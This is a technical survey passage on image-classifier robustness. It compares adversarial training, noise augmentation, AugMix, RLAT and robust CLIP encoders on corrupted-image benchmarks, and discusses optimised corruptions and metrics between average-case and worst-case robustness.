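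Hendrycks and Dietterich attributed most of the early progress on ImageNet-C to better clean accuracy, but they found exceptions. Multigrid networks and MSDNets, which process an image at several scales at once, made slightly more errors on clean images than ResNet-50 (24.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower mCE (73.3 and 73.6 against 76.7).

Experiments that change only the training help separate gains in robustness from the effects of higher clean accuracy. On ImageNet, Gaussian augmentation at $\sigma=0.4$ lowered clean accuracy from 75.9% to 74.2% but raised accuracy on ImageNet-C, with the corruptions applied in memory, from 45.0% to 52.6%. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found that it also lowered clean accuracy, while Ford and colleagues found that it made networks somewhat harder to attack. Higher clean accuracy cannot explain these gains, but resistance to noise can, because noise perturbs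 images in every direction. When Laugros and colleagues divided every score by clean accuracy, their broader training still produced a large gain on common perturbations and almost none under attack.

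## Whether adversarial training helps against common corruptions

In experiments by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training raised a CIFAR-10 network's average accuracy on common corruptions from 76.3% to 80.9%. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) found no such benefit on ImageNet-C. According to Kireev and colleagues, Rusak, Schott and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks from three earlier papers, and these networks did no better than those with standard training.

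The two studies used different photographs, but both used networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. Neither adjusted the perturbation budget used in training. Kireev and colleagues trained their own networks to find out how much the budget matters.

### The effect of the training budget

On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18 with standard training classified 74.6% of images correctly. Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%. With the usual budget of 8/255, accuracy was 73.8%, slightly lower than with standard training.

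Kireev and colleagues attribute the decline at larger budgets to lost clean accuracy. A network that recognises fewer clean photographs starts from a lower accuracy, and resistance to corruption can make up for only part of the loss. The table shows this in their results for $\ell_2$ budgets. It gives accuracy in percent, except in the last column, which is calculated from the others.

| $\ell_2$ training budget | CIFAR-10-C average | Gaussian noise | Fog | Brightness | Average ÷ brightness |
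|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 74.6 | 47.1 | 88.5 | 93.3 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 86.7 | 93.2 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 81.9 | 76.0 | 80.8 | 93.0 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 77.5 | 92.0 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 82.9 | 85.1 | 71.5 | 90.2 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 79.4 | 83.8 | 61.5 | 85.4 | 0.93 |
| 1.0 | 73.7 | 78.4 | 54.1 | 79.0 | 0.93 |

Brightness changes hardly affect these networks, so accuracy on images with altered brightness is a rough substitute for clean accuracy. At a budget of 0.1, for example, clean accuracy was 93.6% and accuracy on the altered images was 92.0%. As the budget rose to 0.1, the networks kept a larger share of their accuracy under corruption and lost little accuracy on the altered images. Above 0.1, that share barely rose, while accuracy on the altered images fell by 13 points.

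The best budget also depends on the corruption. It was 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise. Every budget, even 0.01, did harm on fog and contrast.

Training on a mixture of clean and attacked images also limits the loss of clean accuracy, but it gave similar results to choosing a small budget.

The budget does not fully explain why the earlier studies disagree. Both tested networks trained at 8/255, but Ford and colleagues' network gained more than four points, while Kireev and colleagues' network lost one. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to their smaller network and other training settings. When they trained a larger network of the type Ford and colleagues used, the best $\ell_\infty$ budget gave 84.8%, compared with 75.6% for standard training.

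On RobustBench, CIFAR-10 classifiers with higher robust accuracy tended to do better on corrupted images. This is compatible with these results because most classifiers on that leaderboard are designed for the same attack budget and differ in their size, training data or method. A better method can improve both scores at a fixed budget, even though raising the budget with everything else unchanged improves one and worsens the other.

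The best training budgets for CIFAR-10-C, 1/255 and 0.1, are an eighth and a fifth of those normally used to test adversarial robustness. Kireev and colleagues note that protection against attacks does not extend far beyond the training budget. A network tuned for corruptions would therefore protect poorly against an attacker who can use the full 8/255, and a network trained for that attacker is less accurate on corrupted images.

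Adversarial training also made the networks' confidence more reliable. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. On CIFAR-10-C, training with a budget of 1/255 reduced it from 16.6% to 10.8%. Larger budgets reduced it further, but that alone doesn't show that the classifier is better, since one that gave every class the same probability would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

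### Smaller gains on ImageNet

Kireev and colleagues repeated the search for the best budget on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% to 47.7% with $\ell_\infty$ training and to 48.4% with $\ell_2$ training. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the standard network's 86.6%, so a loss of clean accuracy does not explain why the gains were small.

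Most of the benefit came under heavy corruption. At the strongest severity, $\ell_2$ training raised accuracy from 25.4% to 27.9%, but at the mildest it lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 70.1%. The gain from $\ell_\infty$ training is small enough that it could be due to chance. When Kireev and colleagues trained a related CIFAR-10 model three times from different random starting points, its corruption accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

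They chose each budget by its score on the same corruptions they reported, which could have inflated the results. To check, they chose again using the four validation corruptions. The best budget changed only for $\ell_\infty$ training on ImageNet-100, where the final accuracy stayed the same.

Rusak and colleagues' negative result therefore looks fairly solid for ImageNet. If adversarial training gains less than one point there even at the best budget, it is unlikely to help at budgets chosen for resisting attacks. The CIFAR-10 result shows only that a badly chosen budget can hide a benefit, and on ImageNet the benefit seems to be small at any budget.

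### Overfitting to one strength of noise

Adversarial training at the best perturbation budget did better on CIFAR-10-C than the simplest Gaussian augmentation, which adds noise of one strength to every training image. This is surprising because noise is one of the test corruptions. Kireev and colleagues attribute it to what they call $\sigma$-overfitting, in which a network trained only on images at one distance from the clean ones does worse when the noise is weaker. Blurred images contain hardly any noise, so they are unfamiliar to such a network too. A network trained with noise of $\sigma=0.05$ on every CIFAR-10 training image had 72.0% accuracy on motion blur, compared with 79.1% for the standard network.

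Rusak and colleagues add noise to only half of the images in each batch. When Kireev and colleagues did the same, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C and to 82.2% on motion blur. The best noise level was also higher, at $\sigma=0.1$, because training on the half without noise kept the network accurate on clean images.

Adding noise to half the training images gives an average accuracy of 85.0%, compared with 83.4% for $\ell_2$ adversarial training, but almost all of that lead comes from the three noise corruptions. Averaged over the other twelve corruptions, the published accuracies are 83.9% for noise on half the images, 83.8% for adversarial training, 80.1% for standard training, and 79.4% for noise on every image.

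On ImageNet-100, $\sigma$-overfitting was worse. With noise added to every training image, the best tested value was $\sigma=0.001$, about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 pixel scale, and even this lowered corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 46.7%. Adding noise to half the images raised corruption accuracy to 55.2% but lowered clean accuracy by nearly three points. The resulting network also handled some moderate noise worse than strong noise, with a loss at $\sigma=0.2$ about 1.6 times that at $\sigma=0.45$.

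Kireev and colleagues see Ford and colleagues' method of drawing noise levels at random as a compromise between the other two schemes, because it includes weak noise but leaves few images nearly clean.

Adversarial training didn't have this problem, and mixing in clean images made little difference to it. The usual explanation is that its objective covers all changes up to the maximum length, but the single-step $\ell_2$ attack that Kireev and colleagues used always makes a change of exactly that length, so these networks also trained only on images at a fixed distance. Adversarial training may have avoided the problem because its changes were small enough to keep the attacked images very close to clean ones. A budget of 0.1 is about 1/28 of the length of the noise at $\sigma=0.05$ (about 2.77). If the loss rises steadily from the clean image to the attacked one, lowering it on the attacked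 image also keeps it low in between.

Rusak and colleagues also developed "adversarial noise training", which falls between training on random noise and adversarial training. A second network, the generator, learns to produce noise that makes the classifier fail, while the classifier trains on that noise. Because the noise is independent from one pixel to the next, it is a worst case over kinds of noise, whereas PGD looks for the worst change to each image. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, the method reached 57.7% accuracy on corrupted ImageNet-100 images, compared with 48.4% for $\ell_2$ training. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the generator's output contains some Gaussian noise, which is also one of the test corruptions.

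### How a small budget helps against large corruptions

The corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are far larger than the attacks that these networks trained on. Kireev and colleagues found that the average $\ell_2$ distance between clean and corrupted images ranges from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest brightness change, and is between 2 and 10 for most corruptions. Training with a budget of 0.1 still improved accuracy on 12 of the 15 corruptions.

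The half-space picture explains how this can happen for noise. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ typically moves an image only about 0.1 towards a flat decision boundary, so training that moves the boundary 0.1 further away can prevent most of the errors.

Other corruptions can benefit in a similar way. Suppose that the network's score for the correct label is a linear function $w\cdot x$ of the pixels. A change $\delta$ alters the score by $w\cdot\delta$, and the worst change of length $\varepsilon$ lowers it by

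$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_2 .$$

Training against the worst-case perturbation tends to shrink $\|w\|_2$ relative to the gap between the network's scores for the right and wrong labels. If the direction of $w$ stays the same, the score also becomes less sensitive to pixelation or JPEG artefacts, whatever their norm. But training can also change the direction of $w$, and the network may then respond more strongly to fog.

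A small loss gradient at each training image is not enough to explain the results. Kireev and colleagues also trained a network with a direct penalty on this gradient, which should have the same effect as adversarial training when the budget is very small. The network reached just over 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, about five points less than $\ell_2$ adversarial training. The budget of 0.1 is apparently large enough that the shape of the loss further from the image matters.

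Kireev and colleagues offer the link to Ford and colleagues' geometry only as a possible explanation, because CIFAR-10-C contains many kinds of corruption.

### Training with a perceptual distance

The $\ell_2$ distance between a corrupted image and the clean image poorly predicts how many errors the corruption causes. Fog and brightness changes, for example, have similar $\ell_2$ distances, but fog causes many more errors. For elastic transformation, the distance even falls as the severity increases.

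Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares images by the features that a neural network computes from them. With $\phi_l(x)$ for the output of layer $l$ and $\alpha_l$ for the weight of that layer, it is

$$d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,x')^2=\sum_l\alpha_l\,\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\|_2^2 .$$

LPIPS is a measure of distance between images, with weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look more alike. Kireev and colleagues found that, for every group of corruptions in CIFAR-10-C except noise, LPIPS tracked a standard network's errors across severities better than $\ell_2$ distance did.

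Adversarial training with an LPIPS budget is expensive, because the attack has to find a change to the pixels that keeps all the features within the limit. Kireev and colleagues drop the requirement that the changed features must come from a real image. Their method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), changes the features directly:

1. Run the network on an image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and to the outputs of several layers.
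2. Scale each gradient to a fixed length, with a separate limit for each layer.
3. Run the network again, adding each scaled gradient at its own layer.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss on this second run.

RLAT took 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.3 hours for ordinary single-step adversarial training and 9.4 hours for an earlier LPIPS-based method. The table gives percent accuracy on corrupted images.

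| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6 | 47.5 |
| $\ell_2$ adversarial training | 83.4 | 48.4 |
| RLAT | 84.1 | 48.8 |
| AugMix | 86.6 | 52.3 |
| AugMix with RLAT | 88.5 | 54.8 |
| AugMix with consistency term | 88.6 | 59.3 |
| AugMix with consistency term and RLAT | 89.6 | 61.1 |

RLAT improved AugMix both with and without its consistency term, which penalizes a model for giving different predictions on altered versions of the same image. This suggests that adversarial training and data augmentation help in partly different ways. On ImageNet-100, RLAT added more to AugMix (2.5 points) than to standard training (1.3 points).

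The perceptual part of the method contributed little. AugMix combined with ordinary $\ell_2$ adversarial training reached 88.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, only 0.2 points less than with RLAT. A breakdown by severity in the same paper lists AugMix alone at 86.9%, which would reduce the gain from adding RLAT from 1.9 points to 1.6.

The benefit also did not extend to ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, embroidery and other renditions of objects. Accuracy there was 33.2% with standard training and 33.1% with RLAT.

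Adversarial training can produce better measures of perceptual distance. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), by Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, compares image encoders on the task of picking which of two images is more similar to a third. Adversarially trained CLIP encoders did much better than the ordinary versions, even on unattacked images.

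### AdvProp and separate normalisation layers

AdvProp, a method by Cihang Xie and colleagues (2020), is designed to provide the benefits of adversarial training without the loss of clean accuracy. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature using its mean and variance over a batch of training images. Attacked images have different means and variances from clean ones, so the same rescaling may suit neither. AdvProp trains on both kinds of image, using separate normalisation layers for each and sharing all other weights. After training, the network uses only the layers for clean images.

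In Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, AdvProp had a clean accuracy of 94.7%, compared with 95.1% for standard training and 93.3% for ordinary $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 82.9%, only 0.2 points higher than that of $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues conclude that AdvProp's separate layers are hardly worth using, because they increase training time by up to 50%.

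The averages slightly favour $\ell_2$ adversarial training over AdvProp, but AdvProp did much better on fog. It kept 88.2% accuracy, almost the same as the standard network, while $\ell_2$ training fell to 77.5%. On Gaussian noise AdvProp was worse, with 77.0% against 83.4%. Someone who expects more fog than noise might therefore prefer AdvProp.

Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, separate clean and attacked images at a different point in the network. Their method represents each class by a prototype, a point in the network's feature space, and labels an image by comparing its features with the prototypes. Only clean images update the prototypes, but the rest of the network trains on both clean and attacked images. They report higher accuracy on clean images than earlier adversarial training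 methods, and competitive accuracy on common corruptions.

### Robust CLIP encoders

The harm from a large perturbation budget is easier to see in large pretrained encoders, because they start with broad abilities that adversarial training can destroy. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of making CLIP's image encoder more robust, both of which continue training it on ImageNet photographs without labels.

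The older method, FARE, attacks each image and trains the encoder to describe the attacked image as the original encoder described the clean one. LORE adds a limit on how far the descriptions of clean images may drift. With $\phi_0$ for the original encoder and $\phi$ for the new one, it aims to keep

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\le\rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $\rho$ sets how much drift is allowed. During training, a small additional network increases the penalty on images that exceed the limit.

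The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent for a CLIP vision transformer. The attacks are the first two in AutoAttack, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255.

| Training budget | Clean, FARE | Clean, LORE | Attacked, FARE | Attacked, LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 59.8 | 59.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 56.6 | 57.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2/255 | 52.9 | 55.7 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 4/255 | 42.6 | 50.1 | 10.7 | 17.8 |
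| 8/255 | 27.6 | 41.3 | 10.9 | 21.7 |

Khodabandeh and colleagues plotted ImageNet-C results for training budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and accuracy fell further below that of the original CLIP as the budget grew. For both methods, 8/255 gave the best protection against attacks in the table but the largest losses under corruption. This agrees with what Kireev and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 at budgets above the best one.

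The improvement that small budgets brought on CIFAR-10 is less evident with CLIP. At 2/255, FARE lost a lot of accuracy on corrupted images. LORE lost much less and beat the original CLIP on some corruptions, such as JPEG compression. A budget of 1/255 or lower might do better, but the plots do not include one. CLIP has already trained on a huge variety of web images, so it may have less to gain from adversarial training than a small network trained only on CIFAR-10.

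At each of the three budgets, LORE kept more clean accuracy than FARE and did better on ImageNet-C, which supports the explanation based on clean accuracy. But LORE was also more robust to attacks, so clean accuracy was not the only difference between the encoders.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* uses the term "adversarial training" more loosely, for further training on blurred or noisy images without searching for a worst case. This training helped against the family of corruption the model was trained on but not against others, and it barely changed accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs.

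LORE's results with DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images, suggest that large budgets don't always reduce clean accuracy. When the training budget rose from 4/255 to 8/255, the larger of two DINOv2 encoders stayed at about 80% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, and its accuracy under attacks of 8/255 rose from 11.2% to 21.8%. If lost clean accuracy is the main reason that models trained with large budgets do badly on corruptions, this encoder should do about as well on ImageNet-C at either budget. Khodabandeh and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they ran their ImageNet-C tests on CLIP, whose clean accuracy fell.

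## Corruptions chosen by an adversary

ImageNet-C tests a classifier on large, visible, random changes to an image, while a PGD attack searches for a small change that causes the classifier to mislabel it. If a classifier does well on one test and badly on the other, either the kind of change or the search could be responsible. Separating these explanations requires two more tests, one with small random pixel changes and one with fog that an attacker has designed to fool the classifier.

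Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, tested the same CIFAR-10 network on random pixel changes and on pixel changes found by search. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, optimised fog to cause errors in ImageNet networks. The table combines their results with the accuracy on random fog that Yin and colleagues measured. All the networks had standard training.

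| Kind of change | Drawn at random | Searched for |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes of up to 8/255 (CIFAR-10) | 91.3% | 1.3% |
| Fog (ImageNet) | 57.2% | 11.8% |

In the top row, only the search differs, and it lowers accuracy by 90 points. The bottom row is a looser comparison, because the random and the optimised fog may differ in strength. The network tested on optimised fog also classified images into 100 classes instead of 1,000. Stronger fog could explain its lower accuracy, but having fewer classes can't, because that makes the task easier.

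### How to optimise fog

Programs usually draw artificial fog with the diamond-square algorithm. It sets the brightness at the corners of a square, gives each midpoint the average of the points around it plus a random offset, and repeats this on smaller and smaller squares until it has a cloudy texture. Kang and colleagues let an attacker choose the offsets:

1. Pick a wrong label $y'$ at random and start from random offsets $z$.
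2. Draw the fog and lay it over the photograph $x$ at strength $\varepsilon$. Call the result $F_\varepsilon(x,z)$.
3. Compute the loss $\ell(f(F_\varepsilon(x,z)),y')$, which is low when the network gives the wrong label a high probability.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the offsets, and move them in the direction that lowers it.
5. Repeat from step 2 for 200 rounds, then check the network's answer.

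This attack can only rearrange the clouds, whereas PGD can change each pixel separately. The attack also aims for a specific wrong label, so an attacker who accepts any wrong label could do at least as well.

The other attacks work similarly. The snow attack optimises the brightness and direction of the flakes, and the JPEG attack changes the frequency coefficients that JPEG uses to store small patches of the image. The elastic attack optimises a shift for every pixel, with a maximum of 0.25 to 16 pixels depending on the attack's strength, and smooths the shifts so that neighbouring pixels move together. Kang and colleagues also added an attack with Gabor noise (a pattern of short, striped patches) and one that limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes (the $\ell_1$ norm).

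On example images, random fog and snow hardly affected the classifier, while the optimised versions made it give a wrong answer with high confidence, even though the optimised snow was lighter than the random snow. These examples show that optimising a corruption can make it more harmful to the classifier, but not by how much, because Kang and colleagues did not report accuracy on the random versions.

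### Which training methods help

Kang and colleagues ran each attack at six strengths and divided a network's accuracy by the best accuracy of networks trained against that attack:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the network's accuracy under attack $A$ at strength $\varepsilon_k$, and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the accuracy after training against the attack. The table below shows these scores converted back to average accuracy in percent. All four networks are ResNet-50s, and the last column averages the fog, snow, elastic, JPEG, Gabor and $\ell_1$ attacks.

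| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ attack | Fog | Snow | Elastic | JPEG | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.2 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 8.1 | 16.7 | 1.1 | 9.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 94.6 | 1.8 | 12.1 | 8.5 | 17.4 | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 93.6 | 2.7 | 17.9 | 7.2 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| AugMix | 95.1 | 3.7 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 26.0 | 1.1 | 15.9 |

The standard network averaged 11.8% accuracy over all six strengths of optimised fog. The fog did not simply hide the objects, because networks trained against it still classified 64.7% of images correctly at its greatest strength.

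The four methods rank in the same order here as in Mintun and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-C. But AugMix is clearly better than Patch Gaussian on optimised corruptions, whereas the two had almost the same error on random ones. None of the methods helped against the JPEG attack, which reduced accuracy to about chance.

Adversarial training helped much more. Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100 against either $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ attacks. The last column of the next table is approximate because the paper's average weights the six attacks slightly differently.

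| Training budget | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ attack | All six (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 86.7 | 4.4 | 9 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 85.5 | 36.2 | 25 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 79.8 | 49.9 | 28 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 32/255 | 70.8 | 53.3 | 21 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.59 | 86.6 | 23.0 | 18 |
| $\ell_2$, 9.4 | 76.8 | 48.1 | 34 |

On random corruptions in Kireev and colleagues' ImageNet-100 tests, AugMix beat $\ell_2$ adversarial training even at the best budget. Under optimised corruptions, adversarial training beat AugMix, even with the small $\ell_2$ budget that barely reduced clean accuracy. This comparison isn't exact because the AugMix network had trained on all of ImageNet, but the two standard networks had nearly the same average under attack.

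A ranking by $\ell_\infty$ robustness can also mislead. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 32/255 improved accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack but reduced it under the other six. Kang and colleagues conclude that the larger budget fits the network too closely to one kind of change. Training against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks together took twice the computation of $\ell_2$ training alone and gave almost the same average.

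The best $\ell_2$ training substantially improved robustness to every attack except fog. Adversarial training also often lowers accuracy on fog that no adversary has optimised. AugMix nearly doubled accuracy under optimised fog, and training a larger network, a ResNeXt-101, on about a billion extra images raised it from 10.6% to 19.6%. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, which introduces eighteen new attacks for the benchmark, also reports that a range of techniques can improve robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

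### Between the average and the worst case

If three of 1,000 equally likely changes to an image make a classifier fail, its average accuracy on that image is 99.7%, but its worst-case accuracy, when an attacker chooses the change, is zero. Two groups of researchers have proposed scores between these extremes.

Robey and colleagues count an image as robust if the classifier is right on all but a small share $\rho$ of the changes:

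$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]\ge1-\rho,$$

where $r$ is the distribution of changes. Their quantile accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use the loss instead of a pass mark:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)^q]\big)^{1/q}\Big],$$

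where $\mu$ is again a distribution of changes. At $q=1$ this is the average loss. As $q$ grows, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit only the maximum matters. This $q$ has nothing to do with the norm that limits the size of a change.

For the image with three harmful changes, let the loss be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The scores are then:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 99.7% |
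| Right on at least 99% of changes ($\rho=0.01$) | Pass |
| Right on at least 99.9% of changes ($\rho=0.001$) | Fail |
| Loss norm, $q=1$ | 0.003 |
| Loss norm, $q=10$ | 0.56 |
| Loss norm, $q=100$ | 0.94 |
| Right on every change (worst case) | Fail |

If all 1,000 images in a test set were like this one, the classifier would have an average accuracy of 99.7%, a quantile accuracy of 100% with $\rho=0.01$, and a worst-case accuracy of 0%. If it instead misclassified three of the images under every change and the rest under none, all three accuracies would be 99.7%.

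*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) studies a version of the quantile score without a sharp cut-off. If a share $p$ of the changes causes errors, the loss is $\min(p/\rho,1)$. With $\rho=0.01$, the image in the example has a loss of 0.3.

### What the intermediate scores show

Robey and colleagues also train networks for this kind of robustness. Their method draws random changes to each training image and minimises the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of them, which they compute as

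$$\min_\alpha\ \alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\max(\ell(f(x+\delta),y)-\alpha,\,0)\big].$$

The training concentrates on changes with a loss above the threshold $\alpha$. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent for changes of up to 8/255 per colour value.

| Training | Clean | Random average | Right on 90% | Right on 99% | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4 | 91.3 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
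| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| Quantile method | 93.8 | 93.8 | 91.5 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

The standard network does better than the adversarially trained one when a network must classify an image correctly under at least 90% of random changes, but worse when the threshold is 99%. Robey and colleagues' method does best at both thresholds and loses little clean accuracy, but it doesn't protect against PGD attacks.

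The geometry of Gaussian noise explains how a network can resist 99% of random changes to an image and still fail under attack. Suppose that the nearest boundary is flat and equally sensitive to all 3,072 colour values. Random changes of up to 8/255 per value then move the image towards or away from the boundary with a standard deviation of 0.018, so the network classifies 99% of the changed images correctly if the boundary is 0.042 away. An attacker with the same limit can move the image 1.74 towards the boundary, about 41 times as far. For images, allowing errors on 1% of random changes is therefore much closer to the average case than to the worst case. Robey and colleagues prove that for two classes with normally distributed data, as in linear regression, only protection against the worst change still worsens performance on unchanged data in high dimensions.

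Rice and colleagues' scores cover more of the range, but large values of $q$ are hard to estimate because random samples rarely include the most harmful changes. Their method starts with random changes and uses gradients to move gradually towards those with a higher loss. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the way. At $q=1000$, this gave a standard CIFAR-10 network a score of 4.99, compared with 1.22 from ordinary random sampling. The table gives their estimates for changes of up to 0.03 per colour value, with lower scores being better.

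| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | PGD loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random changes | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

Adversarial training is the worst of the three methods at $q=1$, second at $q=10$ and best from $q=100$ onwards, so the best training method depends on how much weight rare failures should get. Robey and colleagues object that $q$ has no clear practical meaning, whereas $\rho$ is the share of failures that a user will tolerate.

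### Judging a change by its direction

These scores still need a rule for which changes to allow. A limit on size treats every direction alike, although heavy noise can leave an object recognisable while an equally large change turns it into something else. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, call a direction unsafe if moving an image far enough along it would change its true label. They estimate these directions by comparing the image $x$ with training images $\tilde x$ from other classes. Their threat score for a change $\delta$ is

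$$d_{\mathrm{PD}}(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{\beta\,\|\tilde x-x\|_2},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde x-x}{\|\tilde x-x\|_2}.$$

The inner product $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ measures how far the change moves the image towards $\tilde x$. The score is computed with 50 images from each other class and $\beta=1/2$, so a score of 1 means that the change has covered half the distance to one of those images. The same change can score high on one photograph and low on another, and reversing it can also alter its score.

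Muthukumar and colleagues computed this threat score for 30 corruptions from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$, each at five severities. They compared the corruptions with the differences between photographs of different classes, which do change the label. Many corruptions were as large as these differences in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so no limit on that norm could allow the corruptions and exclude the label changes. A limit on the threat score could separate most of the corruptions from the label changes. Noise and blur had low scores even when severe, but weather and digital corruptions, such as fog and contrast, tended to have high scores when severe.

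Noise scores low because it moves an image only slightly in any one direction. The separation is also made easier by replacing one photograph with another, which is an extreme way to change a label. The test doesn't show whether the score would detect a small edit that turns one object into a similar one. Muthukumar and colleagues chose the number of comparison images and the value of $\beta$ heuristically, and they describe their dividing thresholds as coarse.

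They also tested six adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench by running AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16/255 and then shrinking the perturbations to satisfy a limit on the threat score. Accuracy rose for every classifier, from 25% to 32% for the best and from 4% to 17% for XCiT-L12, which moved from last place to fifth. Muthukumar and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the new limit removes unsafe changes. But the formula in the paper applies 16/255 to the threat score as well, which would exclude any change that moves an image more than about 3% of the way towards a photograph of another class. Few of the excluded changes would alter the true label. The search also did not account for the new limit, so a better attack could lower these accuracies.

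### How much comes from the search

When an adversary makes small pixel changes to a standard network's input, nearly all the loss in accuracy comes from the adversary's search for harmful changes. In Robey and colleagues' test, random changes lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points, and changes found by searching within the same limit lowered it by another 90.

Searching for the most harmful change raises the loss less when the attacker has fewer things to vary. Rice and colleagues also tested small rotations, changes of scale, crops and mirror images, which can be described with a few numbers. The average loss of a standard network was 0.45, the same as under random pixel changes, but the highest loss they found was 5.6, compared with 18.1 under PGD. Training on random examples lowered the highest loss by 64%, compared with 22% for pixel changes. With fewer ways to alter an image, random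 training examples are more likely to come close to the most harmful one.

Whether protection carries over depends more on the kind of change than on the adversary's search. Adversarial training on pixel changes helped against optimised snow and elastic distortion, neither of which was used in training, but did little against optimised fog. If the search were the only difference between the two kinds of robustness, this training should have helped against fog too.

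These experiments cannot show exactly how much each factor contributes to the gap for fog. Measuring this would require testing the same networks on random and optimised fog from the same generator at the same strength.
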